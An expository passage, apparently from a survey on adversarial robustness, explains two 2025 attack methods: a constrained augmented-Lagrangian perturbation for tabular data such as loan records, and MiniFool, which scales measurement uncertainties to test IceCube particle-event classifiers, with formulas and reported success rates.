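In many non-image inputs, changing one feature may require changing another. In a loan application, for example, the debt-to-income ratio has to agree with the debt and the income. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) write such rules as inequalities $g_j(x+\delta) \le b_j$ and look for the smallest L2 change that satisfies them and fools the classifier. The functions $g_j$ only have to be differentiable, so a rule can involve ratios or products of features, and no simple projection covers all such rules.

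Their attack uses an augmented Lagrangian with a separate multiplier $\lambda_j$ and penalty parameter $\rho_j$ for each rule, and another pair for misclassification. After each gradient step on the input, it updates

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_j + \rho_j\,(g_j(x+\delta) - b_j)\big).$$

If $\lambda_j = 0.2$ and $\rho_j = 1$, breaking a rule by 0.3 raises the multiplier to 0.5, and satisfying it with 0.5 to spare lowers the multiplier to zero. For each rule that is still broken at set intervals, the attack also multiplies $\rho_j$, up to a maximum, by a constant. The user chooses the constant, the interval and the maximum, but doesn't have to find a weight for each rule.

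Nishad and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered record fooled the classifier and satisfied every rule. With an L2 budget of 0.4 and 300 iterations, their attack succeeded on 45.2% of loan records and 83.8% of network-traffic records. A genetic algorithm that also handles the rules succeeded on 19.4% and 63.4%, and PGD, which doesn't account for them, on 0% and 2.2%. With more iterations and a larger population, the genetic algorithm did better than the new attack on loan records (69.4% versus 56.6%), but each iteration took about six times as long.

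In physics, the weight can have a meaning of its own. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, wanted to know whether measurement errors could flip a network's decision about a particle event. They developed their attack for the IceCube observatory's search for tau neutrinos and minimize

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(\frac{x_i' - x_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 + \beta\,\big(F(x') - g\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty of measurement $i$ and $F$ is the probability of the class that the network originally chose. The target $g$ is usually 0, and $\beta$ is 1 by default.

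Flek and colleagues multiply every uncertainty by a number $s$, instead of searching for $\beta$, and find the value of $s$ at which the decision flips. This is a search over penalty weights in physical units, because multiplying the whole objective by $s^2$ restores the original uncertainties in the first term and changes the weight on the second from $\beta$ to $s^2\beta$. At $s = 0.2$, the effective weight is $0.04\beta$.

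With the default settings, the objective at the original data is at most 1, because $F$ is a probability. The global minimizer therefore changes the measurements by at most one scaled uncertainty in root mean square. If flipping the decision would take a larger change, the attack should fail. Such a failure is informative, whereas for Carlini and Wagner failure only meant that $c$ was too small.

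As $s$ rose, the network's confidence in its original answer fell much faster for about 200 misclassified digits than for about 200 correctly classified ones. After the attack, the network labeled about 80% of the misclassified images correctly. But an unchanged decision doesn't prove robustness. The surrogate uses a probability instead of a logit, so the attack can stall where the network is very confident.
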